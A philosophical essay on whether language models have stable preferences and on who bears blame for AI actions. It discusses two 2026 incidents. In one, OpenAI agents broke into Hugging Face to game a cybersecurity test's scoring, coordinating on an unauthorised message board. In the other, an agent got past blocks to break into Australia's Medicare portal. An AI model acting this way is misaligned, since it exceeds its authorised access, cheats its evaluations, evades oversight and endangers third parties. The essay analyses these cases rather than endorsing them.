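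In one of their own examples, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it and named the explosive. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him how to make it. But perhaps GPT-4 had not identified the explosive until the user named it, or perhaps the name shifted the balance between being helpful and avoiding harm. The extra sentence did more than settle whether the user would know how to make the explosive. This will often happen with language models, because an experimenter usually changes the situation by changing the words, and the words may have other effects.

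Ward and colleagues present these as demonstrations and do not estimate how often GPT-4 would respond in the same way. Their definition assumes that an agent uses a model of cause and effect to choose the best option, and they say it is unclear how far language models do this.

### Fitting utilities to language models

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested preferences on a much larger scale. They drew up a list of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They gave 23 language models (18 open-source and 5 proprietary) pairs of outcomes from the list and asked which they would prefer, requiring an answer of "A" or "B". They repeated the questions with the options in both orders and counted how often each model chose each outcome.

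They then looked for utilities that would explain the counts. They assumed that an outcome's utility varies from one question to the next around an average μ, with a variance σ². If Φ is the standard bell curve's cumulative probability, a model should pick *x* over *y* with probability

$$\Phi\big((\mu_x-\mu_y)/s\big),\quad\text{where } s^2=\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2$$

For example, if the averages are 1 apart and each variance is ½, the model should pick the better outcome 84 per cent of the time. Some set of utilities will always fit best, so they checked whether the fitted utilities also predicted choices left out of the fitting, much as Davidson, Suppes and Siegel had done with their students.

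The fit was better in larger models, which also gave more decisive answers. A model that chose at random would give circular answers for a quarter of all triples of outcomes, picking *x* over *y*, *y* over *z* and *z* over *x*. For the largest models, the figure was below 1 per cent.

Expected utility theory requires more than a noisy ranking, so Mazeika and colleagues also offered the models lotteries. They compared the utility of each lottery with the average utility of its prizes, and found that the gap was smaller in models that scored higher on a test of general knowledge. The same was true when the models had to judge the odds themselves, as with the result of a future election. In 20 short scenarios, larger models also tended to value situations by their likely results. This pattern disappeared when the researchers made the probabilities unrealistic.

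Some of the inferred values were alarming. The researchers fitted a curve of the form $a\ln N+b$ to the utility of saving $N$ people from each country, and estimated that GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. This figure is quite sensitive to small errors. If two countries' curves have the same $a$, the exchange rate is $e^{(b_2-b_1)/a}$, so halving the distance between the curves reduces a rate of ten to one to about three to one.

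Mazeika and colleagues also asked models about futures in which their preference between two outcomes had reversed. Larger models' answers more strongly disfavored reversals of their stronger preferences. These answers look like the preferences about preferences that Jeffrey described. But as with his smoker, an ordinary preference could explain them, since a model with reversed preferences might bring about outcomes that it now ranks lower.

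Mazeika and colleagues also examined what happens inside the models. While a language model processes a description, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A simple formula applied to these numbers could predict the utilities, and in larger models the predicted utilities matched the choices almost as well as utilities fitted to the choices themselves. David Lewis, who thought that beliefs and desires are inner states identified by what they cause, would have found this more interesting than the choices alone. But it shows only that the activations contain information about the utilities. Showing that this information produces the answers would require altering the activations and checking whether the answers change as the utilities predict.

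### Wording, order and indifference

If a questionnaire measures a person's values, her answers should not depend much on whether the options run from "very important" to "not at all important" or the reverse. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested this in *Randomness, Not Representation* with five leading language models and 180 survey questions that people in 15 countries had answered. They reversed the order of the options and varied whether the model had to reply with a number or with the words. These changes often shifted the answers by more than the typical difference between countries.

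Khan and colleagues also report that the main findings of Mazeika and colleagues do not replicate in a model that is allowed to say it is indifferent. A forced choice makes preferences look complete, because the model has to pick something. Revealed preference has the same problem, because it counts an official with no settled view as preferring whichever programme she happens to choose.

The original study has a partial answer to these criticisms. It averages over both orders, so a model that always answers "A" is scored as evenly divided. A defender could add that developers train models to avoid sounding biased, so a model may choose "indifferent" whenever it can, even if its other choices show a consistent leaning. Mazeika and colleagues similarly say that GPT-4o may deny valuing one country's people above another's if asked directly. However, if training can make a model's answer about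 indifference unreliable, it can also make its answer about parrots unreliable.

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) proposes a way to test for indifference without offering it as an answer option. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word or symbol, so a researcher can read off the probabilities of "A" and "B". If the model is indifferent and has no bias towards the first option, each should get half. Any probability on other words is a sign that the model's preferences are incomplete. The paper treats completeness and transitivity as conditions to test, since nothing in the design of a language model guarantees them.

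Later studies find the answers orderly but differ on what produces the order. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the fitting procedure on seven newer models, using questions about religions, animals, countries and policies. On average, the fitted utilities predicted 94.4 per cent of the choices the researchers had held back, and the lowest of the 28 results was 88.9 per cent.

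*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) argues that a single ranking with random noise cannot explain the remaining inconsistencies. Its test is stricter than checking for circular preferences. Suppose a model picks a parrot over a cat 80 per cent of the time, and a cat over a goldfish 80 per cent of the time. If it has one ranking and the same kind of noise affects every option, it should pick the parrot over the goldfish at least 80 per cent of the time. A figure of 60 per cent would not make the preferences circular, but it would conflict with this explanation. The paper found significant violations of this sort in every model and set of questions it examined. Keeping the wording and the order of the options fixed did not remove them.

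This is strong evidence against the simplest kind of utility model, but Mazeika and colleagues allow the noise to be greater for some outcomes than for others. If the goldfish's utility varied a lot and the other two hardly at all, a single ranking could give 92 per cent for parrot over cat, 63 per cent for cat over goldfish and only 74 per cent for parrot over goldfish. To choose between the explanations, we must compare how well they predict new choices. The title of the 2026 paper states its conclusion, that several rankings predict better than one. Perhaps these models have conflicting preferences, as Buchak suggested some people do.

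Another way to check for a single utility function is to increase the amount in one option step by step while keeping the other option fixed. A model that values larger amounts more should switch options only once, as one of Davidson's students did when the prize went up. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) varies the options this way and compares models' immediate answers with those they give after writing out their reasoning.

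Prices can also be used to test whether preferences are consistent. If someone would pay $30 for a lamp and $50 for a chair, she should be willing to pay about $20 to exchange the lamp for the chair. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, found that language models' answers to such questions do not fit any single utility function. The models were estimating what a particular person would pay, so the result is a reason for caution about letting a program shop for someone, but it does not show that the models have inconsistent preferences of their own.

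### From answers to actions

Mazeika and colleagues describe their main method as a study of stated preferences, meaning what a model says it would do, such as which painting it would save from a fire. When they let models answer in their own words, the largest ones named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time. That is far better than chance when there are many options, but it only compares one kind of answer with another and doesn't show whether the models would act on their stated preferences.

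*Alignment Revisited* (2025) tried to compare models' stated and revealed preferences. It asked them about a general principle and then about specific cases, sometimes changing how it described the same facts, for example by giving the number of people a treatment would save. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) objects that answers about specific cases are still statements. It instead gave models a choice between real tasks. It also observed what they did when they could act freely, and found that different models behaved differently in this setting. One of the 2026 studies it cites found that models agree almost perfectly in the values they state but often don't act according to those values.

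*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* connects the two kinds of evidence most directly. It fitted the utilities, then used the rankings in behavioural experiments, and describes the result as a gap between utility and behaviour. A model may therefore answer very predictably without being motivated by the outcomes it ranks highly.

Functionalists identify desires partly by their role in producing choices, so a gap between a model's stated preferences and its behavior matters more to them than an occasional cycle in those preferences. If a ranking affects how a model fills in questionnaires and little else, they have some reason to call it a record of opinions rather than desires. People's stated values also sometimes fail to match their conduct, but we can usually infer what they want from plenty of other conduct.

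Even a model's real actions are not enough to identify its preferences. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) studies choices in games with several rounds, where the value of a move depends on what the other player does next. A model may refuse to cooperate because it cares only about its own score, because it expects its partner to cheat, or because it plans badly. The paper therefore estimates preferences and planning together. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that we cannot separate an agent's planning from its reward using behaviour alone, so these estimates depend on the assumptions about planning.

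### The motive for a break-in

In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's internal AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's early account was that the agents did this on their own to steal the test's solutions. In August, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, concluded instead that the attack seemed to be motivated mainly by a wish to understand how the test's scoring program worked.

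Two METR staff members and a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI. beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reprints the opening of their report, which states that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where the report notes it. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, a summary on a company blog, about 1,200 agents that should have been working separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board, and 700 took part in the attack.

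How the agents spent their time is good evidence about their aims. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that they found a general way to cheat within four hours, then worked together for days on getting the scoring program to accept the results. In Bratman's terms, the scoring program set the problems they tried to solve and guided what they did next. Agents that wanted only a copy of the solutions would have had less reason to do this work. The evidence is weaker on why they wanted to understand the scoring. They may have wanted this knowledge as a means to a high score, and MacDermott and colleagues showed that a means can look just like an end.

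The agents also left written records, including messages to one another. Anscombe would have asked them why they were doing it, and their written reasoning may seem to contain the answer. This reasoning is in one respect better evidence than a suspect's statement to the police, because an agent that writes down its reasons before acting is not yet making excuses. But messages to other agents may be attempts to persuade them. A model may also produce reasoning because its instructions call for it, as when Ward and colleagues told GPT-4 to print its "internal reasoning" in the banana game. And noze reports that 7 per cent of the transcripts the investigators examined were "spoofed".

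Even a genuine record of an agent's reasoning may not give the reason it acted, a problem Davidson raised about people. With a program, we can investigate this by experiment. Suppose we replaced a passage about the scoring program in the agent's written reasoning with one about something else. If the agent still did exactly the same thing, the original passage was probably not why it acted. If its behavior changed to fit the new passage, we could give its written reasoning more weight.

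The counterfactual test would require running the agents again, in a closed copy of the original situation, after giving them what they were supposedly looking for. One way is to give them a description of the scoring program that reveals no way to cheat. Agents that had wanted to know how the scoring worked would then have what they wanted, while agents that had wanted the solutions would still have a reason to break in. Giving one group the solutions and another a full description of the scoring program would be less informative. If all the agents ultimately wanted a high score, either might provide one, and both groups would stop trying to break in.

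The agents would have to believe the description, and a control group would need an equally long document about something irrelevant. The experimenter would also have to repeat the whole group's run many times, because one agent's suggestion on a shared message board can influence hundreds of others. The 700 agents that took part are therefore not 700 independent pieces of evidence about a motive. Some may have joined because others asked them to, and about 500 did not join.

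According to The Decoder, METR wants AI companies to record incidents like this one and investigate the most serious, asking what "motives" were behind them and how training and deployment produced those motives. Ideally, independent researchers would conduct or at least review the investigations. They could run the experiment only if the company gave them the same models and enough computing power to rerun the agents as a group.

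## 2004 to 2026: whether an AI system's choices are its own

Even if investigators could establish why OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, they would still have to decide who was to blame. Philosophers took up this kind of question in the early 2000s. They worried that there might be no one to blame for what a machine did once machines learned for themselves how to behave.

### The responsibility gap

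Suppose the bakery replaces its mechanic with an inspection program. The program learned to tell worn brake lines from sound ones using photographs of thousands of lines, and nobody wrote the rule it applies. It approves a van with a worn line, and the same accident follows. In "The Responsibility Gap" (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that machines like this cause harms for which we cannot fairly blame anyone.

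1. We can fairly blame someone for a harm only if she could have foreseen it and had enough control to prevent it.
2. The people who make and use a learning machine cannot foresee what it will do in each case, and they do not control it while it works.
3. We cannot fairly blame the machine either.
4. So learning machines will cause some harms for which nobody is to blame.

Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about weapons in "Killer Robots" (2007). He imagined a weapon that chooses its own targets and bombs soldiers who have surrendered. Its programmers may have warned the army that it could make choices they had not foreseen. The commander sent it out but did not choose the target. Sparrow thought we can hold something responsible only if we can punish it, and he doubted that a machine could suffer. He compared such weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for an officer to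 control them fully but are too young to take full responsibility.

According to *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, Johannes Himmelreich defines a responsibility gap as a case in which something performs an act for which we would hold a human responsible, but no one is fully responsible for it. If a hurricane wrecks the market stall, nobody is to blame, but there is no gap because nobody thinks that anyone should be blamed. The inspection program's mistake does look like a gap, since we blamed the mechanic for passing a worn line.

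### Keeping people answerable

Deborah Johnson argued in 2006 that computer systems are part of the moral world but are not moral agents. Designers build their purposes into a system and users add their own, so she would judge the designer, the system and the user together and hold the people responsible. Her argument supports the third premise, but it doesn't show that the people had enough foresight and control to be responsible.

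Himmelreich (2019) challenges the claim about control. A commander who decides whether to deploy a weapon has some control over whether it kills anyone, even if he does not pick its targets. Alex Leveringhaus, as reported in *Guilty Artificial Minds* (Stuart and Kneer 2021), holds that a user is responsible for what an AI system causes if she knowingly ran the risk. The maker of the inspection program could not have known that it would pass this particular van, but she could have learned from tests how often it misses a worn line, so she bears some responsibility. Running a known risk is not always a fault, though, since everyone who drives a car runs one.

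Suppose the mechanic missed one worn line in 100 and the program misses one in 1,000. If every missed line hurts someone, switching to the program lowers the probability that a worn line will cause an injury from 0.01 to 0.001. When we compare the program with the mechanic, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula gives the bakery's owner a blameworthiness of 0. If she had turned down another program at the same price that misses only one in 10,000, her blameworthiness would be 0.001 − 0.0001 = 0.0009.

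People who take unreasonable risks therefore remain to blame, and a responsibility gap can arise only where everyone was careful. Even then, it is debatable whether anything is missing. We blamed the mechanic because he knew about the wear and cared more about his free hour. If the program overlooked the wear because of a shadow in the photograph, it showed the stallholder no disregard, and she has no more to resent than if a careful mechanic had missed a hidden crack. The gap is more troubling if a program detects the wear, weighs the danger against a late delivery and passes the van anyway, because that is much closer to what the mechanic did.

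In "There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap" (2021), Daniel Tigard denies that there is a gap. He thinks our ways of holding one another responsible are flexible enough to cover new technology. On an approach like his, we might criticise the program's priorities, ask its maker to explain them and expect the owner to compensate the stallholder. None of the three would have to bear every kind of responsibility we attributed to the mechanic.

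### What companies and programs have in common

Christian List (2021) compares programs with organised groups to argue that a program could itself be responsible. He and Philip Pettit had argued earlier that a group can reach a decision that most of its members reject. Suppose the bakery's three directors must decide whether to send out a van with a doubtful brake line. They agree that it should go only if the brake line will last the day and the delivery is urgent.

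| | Will the line last? | Is the delivery urgent? | Send the van? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Director B | Yes | No | No |
| Director C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the board votes on the two reasons and acts on the results, it sends the van out, although two of the three directors think it should stay. If the van then crashes, we can criticise the company's decision without attributing it to most of the directors.

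List thinks that a sufficiently autonomous AI system is an agent in the same sense. It has states that represent the world and states that motivate it, and it can act on both. He proposes that regulators permit such a system in high-stakes settings, including many in medicine, finance and war, only if the system is itself fit to be held responsible or someone has agreed in advance to accept liability for it.

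*Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability* objects to both conditions. Requiring systems to be responsible could exclude a medical program that makes fewer mistakes than doctors but cannot make moral judgements. If nobody is at fault, making someone liable just to fill the gap burdens a person who does not deserve it. A no-fault insurance scheme could compensate injured patients instead. The paper also questions the comparison with groups. Directors help to make up a company and have agreed to their roles in it, but no one stands in that relation to a program. A developer may also lose the ability to supervise a program that keeps learning after it is sold.

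The complaint about fairness seems overstated. The bakery's owner had to pay for the mechanic's negligence though she was not at fault, but that is not obviously unjust, since she profits from the vans and can insure them. A developer is often in a similar position, and it keeps much control over the program if it runs it on its own computers. The paper's point about scale is stronger, because existing rules of this kind cover harms such as those from contaminated food, which are much smaller than the harm a mistaken military strike could do.

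### What a responsible program would need

Suppose the inspection program now runs on a language model and can explain why it passed a van. Its choices would be its own only if it had lasting preferences. The evidence that language models have them is mixed, but this need not disqualify the models, because people are inconsistent too.

A greater difficulty is that whoever writes the program's instructions can change what it pursues. If it passes worn lines when told to avoid late deliveries and rejects them when told to avoid accidents, its choices reflect its instructions more than any values of its own. If it refused to pass a dangerous line under either instruction, the refusal would show a priority of its own. We judge employees similarly, expecting them to follow most instructions and refuse a few.

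List also requires a responsible system to make moral judgements and act on them, and to have the relevant knowledge and control. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability* calls such systems "highly theoretical". They are less theoretical now that language models discuss moral reasons and refuse some requests, but a program can write about danger without responding to it. We could apply Fischer and Ravizza's approach by varying the reasons and watching what the program does. For example, we could tell it that the van will carry schoolchildren, that the driver knows about the worn line and accepts the risk, or that the whole route is flat. If its decisions changed in a pattern we could understand, we would have evidence that it responds to moral reasons.

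Some philosophers would require more of a moral agent. In an earlier version of their paper, Stuart and Kneer quote Gunnar Björnsson and Kendy Hess, who suggest that to be a full moral agent, a company might have to be capable of guilt and indignation as well as act freely and recognise moral considerations. Philosophers would disagree about a program that gave the children's safety its proper weight but could not feel guilty, much as they disagree about the psychopath.

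The program did not choose its values, which came from training. In Mele's thought experiment, Beth did not choose hers either, because neuroscientists gave them to her, and philosophers disagree about whether that excuses her. Training is closer to what the neuroscientists did than to an ordinary upbringing, because a developer can aim at particular values, test the result and retrain the program until the developer is satisfied. But the developer could not escape blame by showing that the program was responsible, since two agents can each be fully responsible for the same outcome, as two assassins can be for one death. If the neuroscientists foresaw that Beth would commit a crime, they are to blame for it whether or not she is.

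Accountability also seems to require something that a sanction could affect. A company can hold money and lose it, but a program has no legal personality, so *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability* expects its developer to hold any funds for compensation, which means that a company would be paying. A fine would also not deter a program whose choices do not depend on money, whereas a large enough penalty would have kept the mechanic at work. The developer could retrain the program, which might well change its later choices, but Strawson would regard this as managing the program rather than blaming it.

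Attributionists have less need for sanctions. If the program has its own priorities, they can criticise those priorities even if nobody can punish the program.

### Which thing made the choice

It is also unclear what "the program" is. If thousands of garages use the same language model, each with its own cameras and instructions, at least four things might be the program that passed the bakery's van.

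| Possible agent | Reason to blame it | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The trained model | It carries the results of training from one job to the next, and retraining can change it | It does nothing until someone runs it, and other garages are running it too |
| One running instance | It inspected this van | It stopped when the inspection ended |
| The character it presents | Users judge its stated values and its manner | The same model can present a different character tomorrow |
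| The model with its tools and instructions | It had everything needed to release the van | The bakery and the developer supplied much of it |

How we describe the attack on Hugging Face depends heavily on what we count as the agent. If every instance ran the same model, and the model is the agent, then one agent both joined the attack and stayed out of it. If each running instance is an agent, then some agents took part and others did not, and we might judge them differently.

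In 2023, Murray Shanahan and colleagues described a language model's conversation as role play. The model plays one character and could as easily play another, so resenting the character may be like resenting the villain in a play. But a program that releases a dangerous van while playing a part has still released it, just as an actor who really picks someone's pocket during a performance has stolen a wallet.

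In "What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models" (2025), David Chalmers attributes "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires" to a system if we can interpret its behaviour as that of something with beliefs and desires. These might satisfy Daniel Dennett, but they leave open whether the system has any experience, so they would not satisfy someone who thinks that responsibility requires the capacity for guilt.

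We could narrow the candidates by changing one part of the system at a time. If other models also pass the van when they receive the bakery's instructions, the instructions probably explain the choice. If only this model passes it, and does so under many different instructions, we have more reason to attribute the choice to the model.

Once we include the instructions, it is hard to leave out the people who wrote them. The agenda for the Institute for Ethics in AI's conference in Oxford, *Artificial Intelligence and Collective Agency* (2025), lists a talk by David Storrs-Fox on whether a mixed group of humans and AI systems can be blameworthy. The bakery might be such a group if the owner writes the instructions, the program inspects the vans and the drivers rely on its reports. Friedenberg and Halpern's method could divide the group's blame among its members. But it would base the program's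 share on how much difference the program made, whether or not anyone can fairly blame a program.

### How people blame robots

Later experiments by psychologists and philosophers have often contradicted Sparrow's claim that people "typically baulk" at the idea that a machine could be morally responsible. Stuart and Kneer cite experiments by Bertram Malle and colleagues in which roughly 60 to 70 per cent of participants were comfortable blaming an artificial agent for breaking a moral norm. In some trolley experiments, participants blamed a robot more than a human for failing to divert the trolley.

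Stuart and Kneer ran an experiment with 513 people in the United States. Each participant read about Jarvis, who manages potato fields and uses a new fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. In different versions, Jarvis was an employee, a company or a robot that "can make its own decisions", and either knew about the pollution or did not. In one ending, a dry season leaves the water badly polluted and many people fall seriously ill. In the other, heavy rain dilutes the fertiliser and nobody is harmed. Participants rated Jarvis's conduct and state of mind on scales from 1 to 7.

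Participants judged the act about equally wrong whichever of the three agents Jarvis was, and much more wrong if Jarvis knew about the pollution. They also attributed similar knowledge to all three. Stuart and Kneer suspected that people might be speaking loosely when they said the robot "knew", so they offered weaker wordings, such as that Jarvis "had information" about the pollution. Participants did not favour these for the robot.

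Blame followed a different pattern. When people fell ill, participants blamed the robot less than the employee or the company. If the robot knew about the pollution, they also blamed it less when people fell ill than when nobody did, although human beings usually get more blame after a bad outcome. Stuart and Kneer suggest that when there are victims, people want a human to answer for the harm, so they play down the robot's part. If they are right, people are already trying to close the responsibility gap. One practical danger is that a robot trained on people's expressions of blame might learn to choose the riskier course, because people would blame it less when the harm occurred.

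The evidence for this last pattern is fairly weak. Only 181 participants read about the robot, or about 45 for each version of the story. The difference between the two endings was just significant when the robot knew about the pollution (p = 0.047) and not quite significant when it did not (p = 0.078). The evidence is stronger that the ending affected blame for the robot differently from blame for the employee and the company.

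Kneer and Stuart's *Playing the Blame Game with Robots* also reports a second experiment, with 347 participants, which did not find less blame for the robot after a bad outcome. This time Jarvis was always a robot that knew there was a 20 per cent chance of pollution, and the experimenters varied its abilities. The simplest version had concepts such as potatoes and dollars but not pollution or human health. A more capable version had all of these concepts, could converse, and formed hypotheses about what people were thinking. The most capable version also had something like emotions.

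Participants blamed the simplest robot much less than the other two, but giving a robot emotions made no significant difference. Kneer and Stuart conclude that people start to blame a machine once it can understand other minds. That may be right, but the second robot also gained the concepts of pollution and health, and the experiment cannot show which change mattered. A robot without the concept of pollution would not have understood the risk, even if it understood people well.

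They also argue that a more capable robot takes some of the blame away from the company that uses it. Participants thought the company acted less wrongly when its robot was more capable, but the corresponding difference in blame fell just short of significance (p = 0.055). Another possible explanation is that the company deserves more blame when its robot is less capable, because putting a robot with no concept of pollution in charge of fertiliser is a worse decision than using one that understands the danger. In that case, no blame would have moved between the company and the robot.

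### Law without a machine's intention

Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin proposed in 2024 that the law should treat AI programs as "risky agents without intentions". Many legal rules make liability depend on a state of mind. In the United States, for example, a politician who sues for defamation must show that the defendant knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. If a language model produces a false claim that she committed a crime, and the model has no state of mind, its developer might escape liability.

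Ayres and Balkin would avoid this by holding the people and companies behind a program to objective standards, such as taking reasonable care to reduce the risk. The law already holds people to such standards in many areas. To decide whether the bakery's mechanic was negligent, a court can compare what he did with what a reasonable mechanic would have done, without measuring his utilities. It could likewise ask whether a reasonable maker of the inspection program would have tested it on more photographs.

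California's AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026, is narrower. It covers lawsuits against anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm, and it bars defendants from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute what caused the harm and whether it was foreseeable, and argue that someone else was partly at fault.

The maker of the inspection program therefore could not defeat the stallholder's claim by saying that the program acted on its own. She could still use Matthias's point about unpredictability to argue that nobody could have foreseen this kind of mistake, but she would have to support that argument with evidence about her tests and warnings.

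### The Medicare portal

The Australian government faced these questions in 2026, after an OpenAI agent broke into a website belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* gives a timeline based on documents tabled in parliament. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an internal agent without the usual safeguards was researching medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from another government body, then turned to Medicare's statistics portal. There it found a way to run instructions on the server without an account or password, which it used to read parts of internal files and create a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

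Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that the agent "didn't accept 'no' for an answer", as Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports. That description fits a person who climbs a fence after a guard turns her away, but whether it fits the agent depends on whether the agent treated the blocks as refusals or as technical faults to work around. Researchers could test this by running the agent on a copy of the portal and varying the message it gets when blocked, from a plain error code to a notice that the files are confidential. If it stopped only for the notice, it would have some sensitivity to reasons, and the real portal may not have given it a clear reason to stop.

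Officials could question OpenAI without settling whether an AI system's choices are its own. The company had documented the breach by 12 August but did not tell the government until 10 September, when it emailed an address for tip-offs from the public. In October, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before a parliamentary committee in Sydney. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he said that the company had wanted to understand the facts first, but that its response "was not good enough". He also agreed that the breach might never have come to light if OpenAI had not reported it. He was answering for what the company did after it discovered the breach, which depended on what people knew and decided.

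Holding the company criminally responsible for the break-in itself is harder. Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* quotes a lawyer, Blaine Hattie, on the offence of unauthorised access to restricted data. He explained that an AI agent has no legal personality, so in law it cannot have intent or knowledge. A prosecutor would have to prove that the person or company that deployed the agent had the necessary state of mind, which is very difficult if they neither directed nor foresaw what it did. OpenAI said that its models "took actions we did not intend". This may well be true, but it leaves open whether the company took an unreasonable risk.

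HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the Australian Federal Police told the parliamentary inquiry they had not begun an investigation, because nobody had formally reported a crime. On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the incident. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes plans for a safety regulator and a possible new offence of "failure to prevent". A company would commit the offence if a model it had developed engaged in harmful conduct and the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm.

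Under such an offence, nobody would have to prove that the model intended anything, but courts would have to decide which steps were reasonable. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, said OpenAI could have prevented such break-ins by disconnecting the computer from the internet. Disconnecting it would also have stopped an agent from researching public websites. A prosecutor might do better to ask why the agent lacked the usual safeguards, or why the company took almost two months to document what had happened.

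The government also plans to make companies report such incidents. ČT24's *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident spojený s OpenAI* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic told parliament they would welcome this requirement and conceded that reporting is currently voluntary. The government intends to introduce an AI bill in 2027, and HeadTopics reports that companies that report incidents promptly can expect some protection from penalties.

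Expected utility theory helps to explain why companies might need a government incentive to report a breach. Suppose a company thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that anyone else will discover a breach. If reporting it would cost $10 million and concealing it would cost $50 million if someone found out, concealment has an expected cost of $5 million. A company that cares only about money will therefore conceal the breach unless the government brings the cost of reporting below $5 million or raises the cost of being caught above $100 million.
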